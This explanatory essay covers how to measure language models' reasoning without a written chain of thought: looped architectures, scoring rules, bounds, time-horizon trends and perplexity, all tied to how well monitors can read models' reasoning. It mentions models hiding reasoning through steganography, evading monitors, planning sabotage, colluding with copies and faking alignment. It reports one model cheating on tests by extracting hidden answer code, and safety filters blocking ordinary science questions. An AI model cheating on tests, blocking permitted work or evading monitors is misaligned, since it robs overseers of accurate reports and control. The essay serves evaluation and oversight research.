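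When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) didn't mention looping. Pachocki had already said he expected monitoring to get harder even without changes in architecture, so Astra's lower monitorability is not good evidence that it is looped.

"A factor of two" doesn't give an actual depth either, because OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4. *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes 120 for the sake of argument, which would make the limit for Astra 240. An 80-layer model reaches a depth of 880 after writing ten reasoning tokens, so on that assumption it would have far more depth than Astra has without any.

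The number of loops could also change after a model's release, because some looped models can run with more loops than they were trained with. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that a company could increase the loop count under competitive pressure. An outside evaluator who repeated a test might then get a higher score from a model with the same name, still with zero reasoning tokens.

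### Comparing forward passes in different models

The amount of computation in a forward pass varies. A pass goes through 60 layers in DeepSeek V3 and 94 in Qwen3-235B. A looped model could go through several hundred, and some designs can vary the number of loops from one token to the next. Two models that both score 60% with no reasoning tokens may therefore have done very different amounts of computation for each answer.

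Depth alone doesn't explain the differences in scores. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both have about 60 layers, yet DeepSeek V3 got 31.1% of the equations right without filler and Kimi K2 only 18.4%. The size of each layer and the model's training also matter.

The same question arises with Astra. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, describes a test of several OpenAI models in which the author checked that every response used zero reasoning tokens. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves half the time without reasoning tokens. Astra's was about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The author concludes that depth, as OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's testers also saw some hard test runs completed with no reasoning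 tokens, and *Astra is hard to monitor* describes Astra as much better than Sol at working without a chain of thought.

A sevenfold increase could be consistent with Pachocki's statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, from experiments with open-weight models, that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. Seven is about 2.8 doublings, which would take 1.3^2.8, or roughly 2.1 times as many layers, close to Pachocki's limit. According to the post, other differences between the models may have affected the estimate, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

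The post about cache sharing raises another possibility, that a looped model's serial depth could grow with every token, including filler. As a transformer reads a text, it stores some results from each layer in a KV cache, where later positions can look them up. Normally, each layer reads only its own entries, so early layers can't use results from late ones. In a looped model, all the loops could share one set of entries. The first loop on a new token could then read results from the last loop on the previous token, without those results being written out as text. The argument that filler adds no depth would fail for such a model. Whether this applies to Astra depends on its architecture and on how OpenAI calculated the depth.

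Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure intended to distinguish ordinary transformers from designs like these. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that can run without passing through something rooted in natural language. By this measure, even much larger versions of today's models would remain clearly different from designs that can keep feeding unreadable results back into themselves over an entire text. Redwood Research recommends tracking it for AI systems.

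Measuring depth in this way requires architectural details that developers of closed models often don't publish. A no-chain-of-thought test doesn't need those details, but it measures the combined effect of depth, size and training. When a new model scores higher than the previous one, an evaluator can't tell from the score which of these changed. The evaluator can at least keep the filler, reply format and worked examples the same for both models, so that the difference doesn't come from the prompt.

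## Scoring when some responses reasoned or cannot be verified

After the checks, an evaluator often has some responses that involved reasoning and others with no usable count. The rule for scoring these responses can nearly double the result.

Take an invented test in which a model answers 1,000 questions and the checks sort the responses into three groups:

| Group | Responses | Correct | Accuracy |
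|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (zero reasoning tokens) | 700 | 280 | 40% |
| Reasoned | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No reasoning count | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |

The evaluator wants the no-reasoning score, which is the share of the 1,000 questions that the model would get right if it answered all of them without reasoning tokens. The evaluator knows how many of the 700 questions with verified responses the model got right, but not how many of the other 300 it would have got right without reasoning.

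### Four ways to score the other 300 responses

The evaluator can accept these responses, drop them, mark them wrong or retry them:

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 490 ÷ 1,000 | 49% | Too high |
| Drop | 280 ÷ 700 | 40% | Too high if the model reasons more on hard questions |
| Mark wrong | 280 ÷ 1,000 | 28% | Too low |
| Retry | Depends on the new answers | 28% to 58% | Too high if the model reasons when it is unsure |

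Accepting all the responses gives the model credit for answers it may have found only by reasoning. Marking the 300 that reasoned or could not be verified as wrong probably makes the score too low, because the model would probably have got some of them right without reasoning.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning he couldn't turn off, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as incorrect. The model might also have reasoned without the router including that reasoning in the response. Greenblatt thought there was a bit less than a 10% chance that this had significantly inflated Gemini's results. He had capped responses at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference. The model also did badly on four-step questions, which it probably could have answered if it had been reasoning.

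Counting reasoned responses as wrong also makes settings harder to compare, because the score falls when the model reasons more often. If a new prompt cut the reasoned responses in the example from 100 to 20, the score could rise by up to eight percentage points with no change in the model's ability. Greenblatt left the Gemini models off a graph of the effect of filler tokens because they reasoned much more often at some settings than at others.

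Evaluators have faced the same choice with other kinds of invalid response. METR (2026), which estimates how long a task AI models can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours. Dropping the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and accepting them raised it above 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. Dropping the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

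The overall score can also hide how much the scoring rule matters on a single benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how Anthropic's safety filters blocked many science questions sent to Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored it in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI's overall index changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%. If a model reasons mainly on mathematics questions, the evaluator should therefore report the mathematics score separately.

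### Why dropping responses can mislead

Dropping the 300 responses gives the right score only if the model would have done as well on those questions without reasoning as it did on the rest. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defines it to mean that the process that makes data missing is statistically independent of the actual outcomes. He considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

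It is especially doubtful here because models tend to reason on hard questions. Suppose the 1,000 questions include 600 easy and 400 hard ones, and the verified responses break down like this:

| Difficulty | Questions | Verified | Verified and correct | Accuracy when verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Hard | 400 | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Half of the hard questions have no verified response, compared with a sixth of the easy ones. If the model is as accurate on these questions as on the verified ones of the same difficulty, it would get 300 easy questions and 60 hard ones right, or 36% of the total. Dropping the questions without a verified response gives 40%, because a larger share of the remaining questions are easy.

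Weighting the results by difficulty in this way removes some of the error, but probably not all of it. Within the hard group, the model may have reasoned on the hardest questions, in which case the true score is below 36%.

Another model's results can show whether the questions left after exclusions are easier than the full set. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Claude Fable 5 answered and 24.0% on the whole test, so leaving out the rest hardly changed the difficulty for GPT-5.5. For a no-reasoning test, the best comparison is with a model whose reasoning can be turned off.

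Dropping responses that lack a reasoning-token count is easier to defend when the cause of the missing count has nothing to do with the question. If a router sent 200 randomly chosen questions to a host that never reports reasoning tokens, the evaluator could drop those 200 responses without making the test easier. The remaining 800 would still include the 100 that reasoned, which the evaluator would have to handle separately.

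Evaluation software can drop responses even if the evaluator didn't choose to drop them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains that in Inspect, the institute's evaluation program, an error on one question stops the whole test by default. If the evaluator allows some errors, Inspect prints a warning and leaves the failed questions unscored, unless the evaluator sets it to score them anyway. An evaluator who allows errors and programs Inspect to raise one whenever a response contains reasoning would therefore drop those responses.

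### Finding the upper and lower limits

Instead of guessing how the model would have done on the 300 questions, the evaluator can work out the lowest and highest scores that fit the data. Let u be the share of those questions that the model would get right without reasoning. The no-reasoning score is then:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × u = 28% + 0.3u

Since u must be between 0 and 100%, the score must be between 28% and 58%. The gap of 30 percentage points equals the share of questions without a verified response. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses the same method for yes-or-no outcomes in hospital patients, filling in the unknown outcomes first with 0 and then with 1 to get the two limits.

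The upper limit falls if we assume that reasoning never turns a right answer wrong. The model got 90 of the 300 questions wrong, and under this assumption it would also have got them wrong without reasoning. At most 210 could then be right, so the upper limit is (280 + 210) ÷ 1,000, or 49%.

That assumption is plausible for most questions but not certain. A model may abandon a correct first guess, or start reasoning under a tight token cap and run out of tokens before it answers. Each question where this happened raises the upper limit by 0.1 percentage points.

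In statistics, this approach is known as partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Further assumptions can narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 300 questions | No-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| None | 28% to 58% |
| Reasoning never turned a right answer wrong | 28% to 49% |
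| Accuracy matches verified responses of the same difficulty | 36% |
| Accuracy matches all verified responses | 40% |

Manski calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The 40% is more precise than the range of 28% to 49% only because it relies on an assumption that is probably false.

The usual objection is that such limits are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys with missing responses but gave up on them for this reason. Manski replies that researchers should accept a wide range when the data and credible assumptions don't support a narrower one.

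How much the width of the range matters depends on the claim being tested. A range of 28% to 49% is enough to show that the model can answer more than a quarter of these questions without reasoning, but not that it beats another model with a verified score of 40%.

The evaluator can also narrow the range with better records. If the evaluator finds the missing counts and all 200 are zero, 900 responses are verified, and 400 of them are correct. The lower limit rises from 28% to 40%, while the upper limit stays at 49% if reasoning never turned a right answer wrong.

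### Correcting for undetected reasoning

These limits assume that none of the 700 verified responses involved reasoning. If some did, perhaps because a host wrongly reported zero reasoning, even the lower limit of 28% could be too high.

Suppose a share h of these responses involved hidden reasoning and had an accuracy of a₁, while the rest had an accuracy of a₀. The observed accuracy is a mixture of the two:

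observed = (1 − h) × a₀ + h × a₁

Rearranging this gives the accuracy without reasoning:

a₀ = (observed − h × a₁) ÷ (1 − h)

If the observed accuracy is 40%, h is 10% and a₁ is 95%, the corrected figure is (0.40 − 0.095) ÷ 0.90, or about 34%. An audit can put an upper limit on h, as described earlier, and running the same questions with reasoning turned on gives a rough value for a₁.

The formula gives the accuracy on the 630 questions that the model answered without reasoning. To apply that figure to all 700, the evaluator must assume that hidden reasoning was unrelated to difficulty. If the model reasoned on the hardest questions, the corrected score is still too high.

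In the extreme case, the model would have got all 70 of the hidden-reasoning questions wrong without reasoning. The accuracy across the 700 would then be observed − h × a₁, or 30.5%. At the other extreme, it would have got the same questions right without reasoning, and 40% would be correct after all. The results for different values of h, with an a₁ of 95%, are:

| Share with hidden reasoning | If unrelated to difficulty | If the model needed reasoning for every right answer in this share |
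|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| 5% | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 33.9% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 21.0% |

A hidden share of 1% therefore changes the figure by less than one percentage point, but with a share of 20%, the true figure could be about half the observed one. Across all 1,000 questions, a hidden share of 10% among the verified responses would reduce the lower bound from 28% to about 21%.

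The evaluator can use the formula in reverse to estimate how many of the 200 responses without a count involved reasoning. Their accuracy was 60%, compared with 40% for verified responses and 90% for those that reasoned. A mix of the two would have 60% accuracy if 40% of the responses, or 80 of them, involved reasoning. This estimate again assumes that difficulty doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, but the 200 questions may have been easier. The result is a reason to look for hidden reasoning on that route, but it can't replace the missing counts.

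### How retries select lucky answers

Evaluators can retry a question until the model answers without reasoning, so that every question has a verified response. This works if chance alone determines whether the model reasons. But a model may answer immediately when it happens to find the answer and reason when it doesn't, in which case retrying keeps the lucky attempts and inflates the score.

Suppose each of the 100 questions on which the model reasoned has the following pattern over ten attempts:

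- In one attempt, the model finds the right answer internally and replies immediately.
- In three attempts, it replies immediately with a wrong guess.
- In six attempts, it reasons, and would have guessed wrong if it had replied immediately.

If the model had to answer immediately every time, it would be right in 10% of attempts, but among the replies it does give immediately, 25% are right. Retrying until the model doesn't reason would therefore give about 25 right answers on the 100 questions instead of 10, raising the whole test's score by 1.5 percentage points.

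Greenblatt used this kind of retry for one question about the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned at a temperature of zero. At 0.3, he retried until it didn't reason, and it was right eight times out of eight. In his main test of the question, accuracy was about 80%. A model with that accuracy would get eight out of eight about 17% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

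Retries distort the score more if they depend on whether the answer was right. For example, an evaluator might inspect only the wrong answers and rerun any with strange formatting. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt and the evaluator reruns every wrong answer once, the model's expected score rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

*Handling Errors* warns that retries in Inspect can cause a similar problem, because some kinds of question may get more attempts than others. The institute recommends checking afterwards whether retried questions have significantly different results. It is safer to fix the number of attempts in advance, use the same number for every question, and keep all the results. If the model reasons in every attempt at a question, that question remains unverified.

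### Adding sampling error

The range of 28% to 49% applies only to these 1,000 questions. An estimate of how the model would do on similar questions also has sampling error, because another 1,000 would give slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges evaluators to measure this error and report it with their scores.

For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is:

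√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points at the lower limit of 28% and about 1.6 at the upper limit of 49%. A simple way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty is to subtract 1.96 standard errors from the lower limit and add 1.96 to the upper one, which gives a range of roughly 25% to 52%. Without the assumption that reasoning never turns a right answer wrong, the range is 25% to 61%.

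Asking more questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't narrow the range caused by responses the evaluator can't verify, because a larger test also has more of those responses. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions in each group, the range would still be about 27% to 50%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that these two problems are fundamentally distinct.

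The simple formula underestimates the error if the questions aren't independent, for example if ten of them are about the same puzzle. Resampling can allow for this. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues repeated their calculation 10,000 times in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each time drawing new samples of benchmarks, questions within each benchmark, and the model's attempts at each question. In the invented test, the evaluator could resample whole groups of related questions, recalculate both limits each time, and report the 2.5th percentile of the lower limit and the 97.5th percentile of the upper one.

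### What to report

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the exact prompt, the effort setting (`low`) and the number of attempts per question (one), and reports that all 71,000 responses in the filler tests had zero reasoning tokens. It also reports that seven of the 131 responses on a test of computer commands were dropped because the grading program's output was unreadable. The published score on the other 124 is 85%, so a reader can work out that the score on all 131 would be between about 80% and 86%.

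A report on a no-reasoning test should include:

1. **Settings.** The exact model version, the date, the prompt with any worked examples or filler, the reply format, the reasoning setting, the token cap and the temperature.
2. **Host.** The route each request took, including any router, and whether positive controls on that route returned a reasoning count.
3. **Counts by category.** The number of responses and correct answers for verified responses, responses that reasoned and responses with no count, with a breakdown by subject or difficulty where possible. Refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers need their own counts.
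4. **Scoring rule.** How the evaluator scored each category, and how many retries were allowed and why. In the invented test, dropping all 300 unverified responses gives 40%, but so does marking the 100 that reasoned wrong and accepting the 200 with no count.
5. **Limits.** The lower and upper limits with their assumptions, the sampling error, and the largest hidden share that the audit could not rule out.

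## Judging published no-chain-of-thought results

In 2026, Ward and colleagues combined each model's scores on many no-chain-of-thought tests into one figure, its no-CoT time horizon. They estimated that GPT-5.5, without chain of thought, can answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, and that the time horizon of leading models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood Research and three other research organisations and programmes ran the study jointly.

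A three-minute horizon could reflect what the network can compute internally, what it memorized in training, or how well it handles an unusual reply format. It could also be partly due to reasoning that the researchers failed to prevent.

### How the time horizon works

The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety topics such as reasoning about scheming. Some needed a one-token answer, others a longer text or a series of actions. The researchers left these longer tasks out of the headline trend, and adding them changed it little.

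To prevent reasoning, the researchers wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the form of the answer. They don't explain in their summary how they checked that the models complied.

The researchers measured difficulty by the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Some benchmarks already had human times, and they ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and used its estimates.

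They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, H is the time horizon, and b is how steeply accuracy falls as questions get longer. When t equals H, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose a model gets 80% of one-minute questions right and 20% of nine-minute questions. The curve through these two points has an H of three minutes and a b of about 1.26. On this curve, the model would get about 5% of 30-minute questions right.

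The three minutes are human working time, and the model may answer in under a second. Human times also depend on the tools people may use. A person with a calculator needs a few seconds for 37 × 48 + 59, so the problem counts as very easy, although a model without chain of thought has to work it out internally.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than the trend. If Claude's estimates were all twice the true times, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change if Claude overestimated the times for long questions more than for short ones. Ward and colleagues checked for this by using only questions with measured human times, and got a similar doubling time.

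### Measuring difficulty in reasoning tokens

The second scale measures difficulty in reasoning tokens rather than human time. The researchers gave each question to o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in any successful attempt. If it succeeded with 900, 1,400 and 2,600 tokens and failed in the other five attempts, the question's difficulty is 900 tokens.

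Taking the minimum removes much of reasoning models' usual repetition and checking, but it can also pick out a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random eight times has a 90% chance of being right at least once. A hard question could get a low token count because o3-mini stopped reasoning early and guessed correctly.

The researchers dropped a question from this scale if o3-mini failed it all eight times. They say the models they tested rarely solved such questions without chain of thought, so the omission probably matters little for GPT-5.5. It would matter more for a model that can solve questions without chain of thought that o3-mini can't solve even with reasoning.

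GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens on this scale, which means that it correctly answers about half of the questions that take o3-mini at least that many tokens. The horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5.5's network does the equivalent of 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

### The trend and its uncertainty

The main results were:

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's horizon | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 |
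| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | About 7 minutes | About 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | About 25 minutes | About 12,000 |

The interval for human time is wide. A doubling time of 167 days would multiply the horizon by about 4.5 in a year, while one of 691 days would multiply it by 1.44. The interval for tokens is narrower partly because the researchers allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

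Ward and colleagues compare their trend with METR's 182-day doubling time for software tasks done with chain of thought. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

The later estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 40 minutes, is far above this trend. Astra came out in the same year as GPT-5.5, but the estimated range already includes the 25 minutes projected for 2030. Going from 3 minutes to 15 is 2.3 doublings, or about two and a half years at the earlier rate.

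Astra may really have improved that much, but the method is less reliable for such a capable model. The questions the model gets right about half the time have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. In a logistic fit, a question's influence depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gets it right. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Astra's perfect score on arithmetic and its 85% on computer commands show that those tests are too easy to locate its horizon. Evaluators need many questions that take a person around half an hour but have a short answer. Many tasks of that length involve writing a lot of text, which gives the model room to reason in its reply.

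### Whether the horizon is a lower bound

Ward and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on the reasoning a model can do without showing it, for two reasons. Forcing reasoning models to give short answers may lower their scores. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text (steganography), and so do more hidden reasoning than the test measures.

Both would make the measured horizon too low, but undetected reasoning would make it too high. The figure is a lower bound only if undetected reasoning raises it by less than the other two factors lower it.

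The curve from the earlier example gives a rough idea of how much undetected reasoning would matter. Suppose the measured horizon is three minutes, and responses with hidden reasoning are 95% accurate. If the share of hidden reasoning is the same at every difficulty, the correction formula from the section on scoring gives these approximate results:

| Responses with hidden reasoning | Horizon without it |
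|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 minutes |
| 10% | 2.6 minutes |
| 20% | 2.1 minutes |
| 30% | 1.6 minutes |

A few undetected cases would hardly change the result, but 30% would nearly halve it. The prompt format could easily cause an error of similar size in the other direction. If a better prompt raised the model's accuracy on three-minute questions from 50% to 60%, the horizon would rise to about 4.1 minutes.

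Hidden reasoning would probably be more common on hard questions, which would raise the right-hand end of the curve and make it flatter. If a model does almost as well on 30-minute questions as on three-minute ones, it may have reasoned on the longer ones, although errors in the human times could also explain the result.

Even if each model's measured horizon is a lower bound, the growth rate isn't necessarily one. GPT-2 had no separate reasoning phase, so it couldn't have done hidden reasoning before answering. The measured trend is too steep if some newer models did, and too shallow if short answers disadvantage only the newer reasoning models. The effect on a seven-year trend would be limited, though. Halving GPT-5.5's horizon would remove one of about seven doublings since 2019.

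The choice of questions can also raise or lower the horizon. Ward and colleagues note that a different set might improve the models' performance, but a set with more questions that require long chains of dependent steps would probably reduce it. The lower bound therefore applies to questions like the ones in the study.

Reasoning token counts for each response would make the claim much easier to assess. If all of GPT-5.5's responses had a reliable count of zero and no working in the reply, the main remaining sources of error would be the questions and the human times.

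### Separating reasoning from recall and format

A model could also solve a time-consuming problem because it has memorized the answer. If a competition problem takes a person 20 minutes and its solution was in the model's training data, a correct answer counts as success on a 20-minute task, although the model may have done very little reasoning.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but they think the headline figure is still a good, though imperfect, measure of reasoning because many of the other questions require a lot of it. They have kept their datasets off the public internet so that future models don't train on them, and share them on request.

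Comparing the two difficulty scales could help identify memorised questions. If a question takes people 20 minutes but o3-mini solved it with only 50 reasoning tokens, o3-mini may have memorised the answer, in which case GPT-5.5 may have too. An evaluator would still have to look at the question, because some questions are much easier for models than for people.

A more direct test is to change the details. An evaluator can replace 37 × 48 + 59 with 38 × 47 + 61, which is about as hard but has a different answer. For a factual question, the evaluator can change the person or place and keep the same number of steps. To check for format problems, the evaluator can repeat the original questions with a more familiar reply format. Suppose three models all score 60% on the same test and get these results in the follow-up:

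| Model | Original test | New details | Familiar format | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 61% | The model can work out the answers |
| B | 60% | 35% | 61% | The model remembers some of the answers |
| C | 60% | 59% | 78% | The original format lowered the score |

Model A's results don't prove that it worked out the answers in one forward pass. A model that secretly wrote out its reasoning would get similar scores on all three tests, so the evaluator also needs the token checks.

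Model C's improvement needs a similar check. If the evaluator added worked examples to make the format familiar, the examples might also have shown the model a useful method. Using very easy questions in the examples avoids most of this problem.

A single question can require both recall and reasoning. To add the atomic numbers of two elements, for example, a model has to recall both numbers and then add them. An evaluator can test the recall and the addition separately. If the model knows both numbers and can add them when they are given in the question, but fails the full question, its difficulty is with combining the steps.

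### Perplexity and OpenAI's November study

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models affect a model's no-chain-of-thought ability and its control over its written reasoning. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the network learns to predict a very large amount of text and becomes a base model that developers then train further. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

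OpenAI found that models are better at reasoning without chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also help, which fits the earlier discussion of looped transformers. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is:

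L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

The perplexity is eᴸ, and e⁻ᴸ is the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for several models on the company's own code. Microsoft later reported a figure for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If both companies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures correspond to these probabilities:

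| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model that solved open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Text often gives a result without the working, such as a total in a table or the value a piece of code returns. A network that can work out the result internally will predict it better, which is a plausible reason for perplexity to track no-chain-of-thought ability. Pachocki also points out that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures how well a model predicts text, and a no-chain-of-thought test how well it answers questions, without written reasoning.

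The evidence linking lower perplexity to greater no-chain-of-thought ability is mainly a correlation. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that the correlation is strong and that lower perplexity consistently brings more of this ability. draganover also asks all leading developers to publish both figures for their models, as OpenAI has done. But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the correlation may not show that lower perplexity causes the improvement. thezvi raises the same objection to Pachocki's claim that lower perplexity produced a jump in mathematical ability.

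Models released at different times but with similar perplexity provide a better test. thezvi notes that OpenAI's log-perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If perplexity is the main cause, no-chain-of-thought ability should have grown slowly in those years and faster afterwards. The OpenAI results in the cache-sharing post described earlier fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 1.75 times GPT-4's after more than three years, whereas a steady doubling every year would have made it roughly eight times as long. Astra's horizon was then four times Sol's. That test used its own questions, so it doesn't refute the yearly doubling, but it gives reason to doubt that progress was smooth.

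OpenAI treats both no-chain-of-thought ability and control over written reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Инк, models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors in OpenAI's tests. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, it found that more reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, although the November study found that it can increase that control.

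Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they have met a concrete safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This limit would probably slow the growth of no-chain-of-thought ability, but developers could still increase that ability by changing the architecture.

Developers can also choose a model that is easier to monitor for a given task. In its December 2025 work, OpenAI found that a smaller model using more reasoning effort can match a larger one using little, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model then needs more computation, which Инк points out could be expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

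### What developers can check and outsiders can't

A developer can record every token its own models generate and close the reasoning section in advance, even if a model has no setting to turn reasoning off. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models.

The developer also knows the architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before generating each reasoning token. OpenAI could measure how much this change raises a score by comparing two models trained on the same data, one with the change and one without.

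Developers can also test the same model at several stages of training. If the base model already answers most of the questions, later training didn't create the ability. If the score jumps after reinforcement learning, developers can check whether the model learned to reason internally or only to use the answer format. They can also search the training data for the test questions. This is the most direct check for memorisation, though it may miss reworded questions.

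Outsiders have trouble even comparing perplexities. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model with shorter tokens has to predict less text at each step. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models because it had permission to use OpenAI's test data and its model splits text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte instead:

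bits per byte = L ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 and four bytes per token gets 0.29 bits per byte. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.6 and three bytes per token gets the same result, although its log-perplexity looks much better. The comparison is fair only if both models predict the same text.

thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test data is small. The data is OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the company's help.

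Outsiders can write questions that the developer has never seen, and they have less reason to make the model look safe. Ward and colleagues say that their tests need little computation, so cost shouldn't prevent a developer from running them. A developer could run an outside group's private questions, which it couldn't have trained the model on, and let the group inspect the raw tokens.

### From a score to the risk of unseen planning

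Ward and colleagues' test measures how much a model could do without showing its reasoning. They don't claim that models are hiding their reasoning, and they note that some models write out reasoning they don't need. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* makes a similar distinction, since its concerns about evasion come largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring.

They suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to make some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction, whether it is being tested, or which option to choose. They think it is probably too little for a complex long-term plan, such as behaving well during training to keep its own goals, or colluding with other copies of itself. They expect 25 minutes to allow much more subversion.

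This comparison assumes that planning a sabotage is about as hard for a model as a mathematics or programming question that takes a person the same time. Models can be much better at some kinds of task than others, so planning a sabotage could be harder or easier for them than the comparison suggests. A model that multiplies well may still be unable to predict how a monitor will react. A model may also recognise a test almost immediately from small details in the prompt, even if a person would have to study the prompt for some time.

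An agent can carry out a long plan of 100 actions by making a short internal decision before each one and using the results of its earlier actions, without doing one long calculation. To keep track of a hidden plan, it would need to work the plan out again each time or leave useful information in its actions or files. A time horizon measured on short, separate questions doesn't measure whether a model can keep track of a hidden plan in this way.

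Evaluators can test more directly whether a model needs written reasoning for sabotage by giving it a task it could sabotage, once with reasoning allowed and once with verified zero reasoning tokens. Suppose the model succeeds undetected in 40% of attempts when it can reason and 2% when it can't. The sabotage then mostly depends on written reasoning, which a monitor could read. If the model instead succeeds in 38% of attempts without reasoning, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss most of the sabotage. These tests should cover several kinds of sabotage, because a model may need written reasoning for only some of them.

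In such a test, evaluators still tell the model to attempt sabotage, so the test measures ability. To find out whether a model would attempt sabotage on its own, they have to watch what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, and judge its actions and their results as well as anything it writes.
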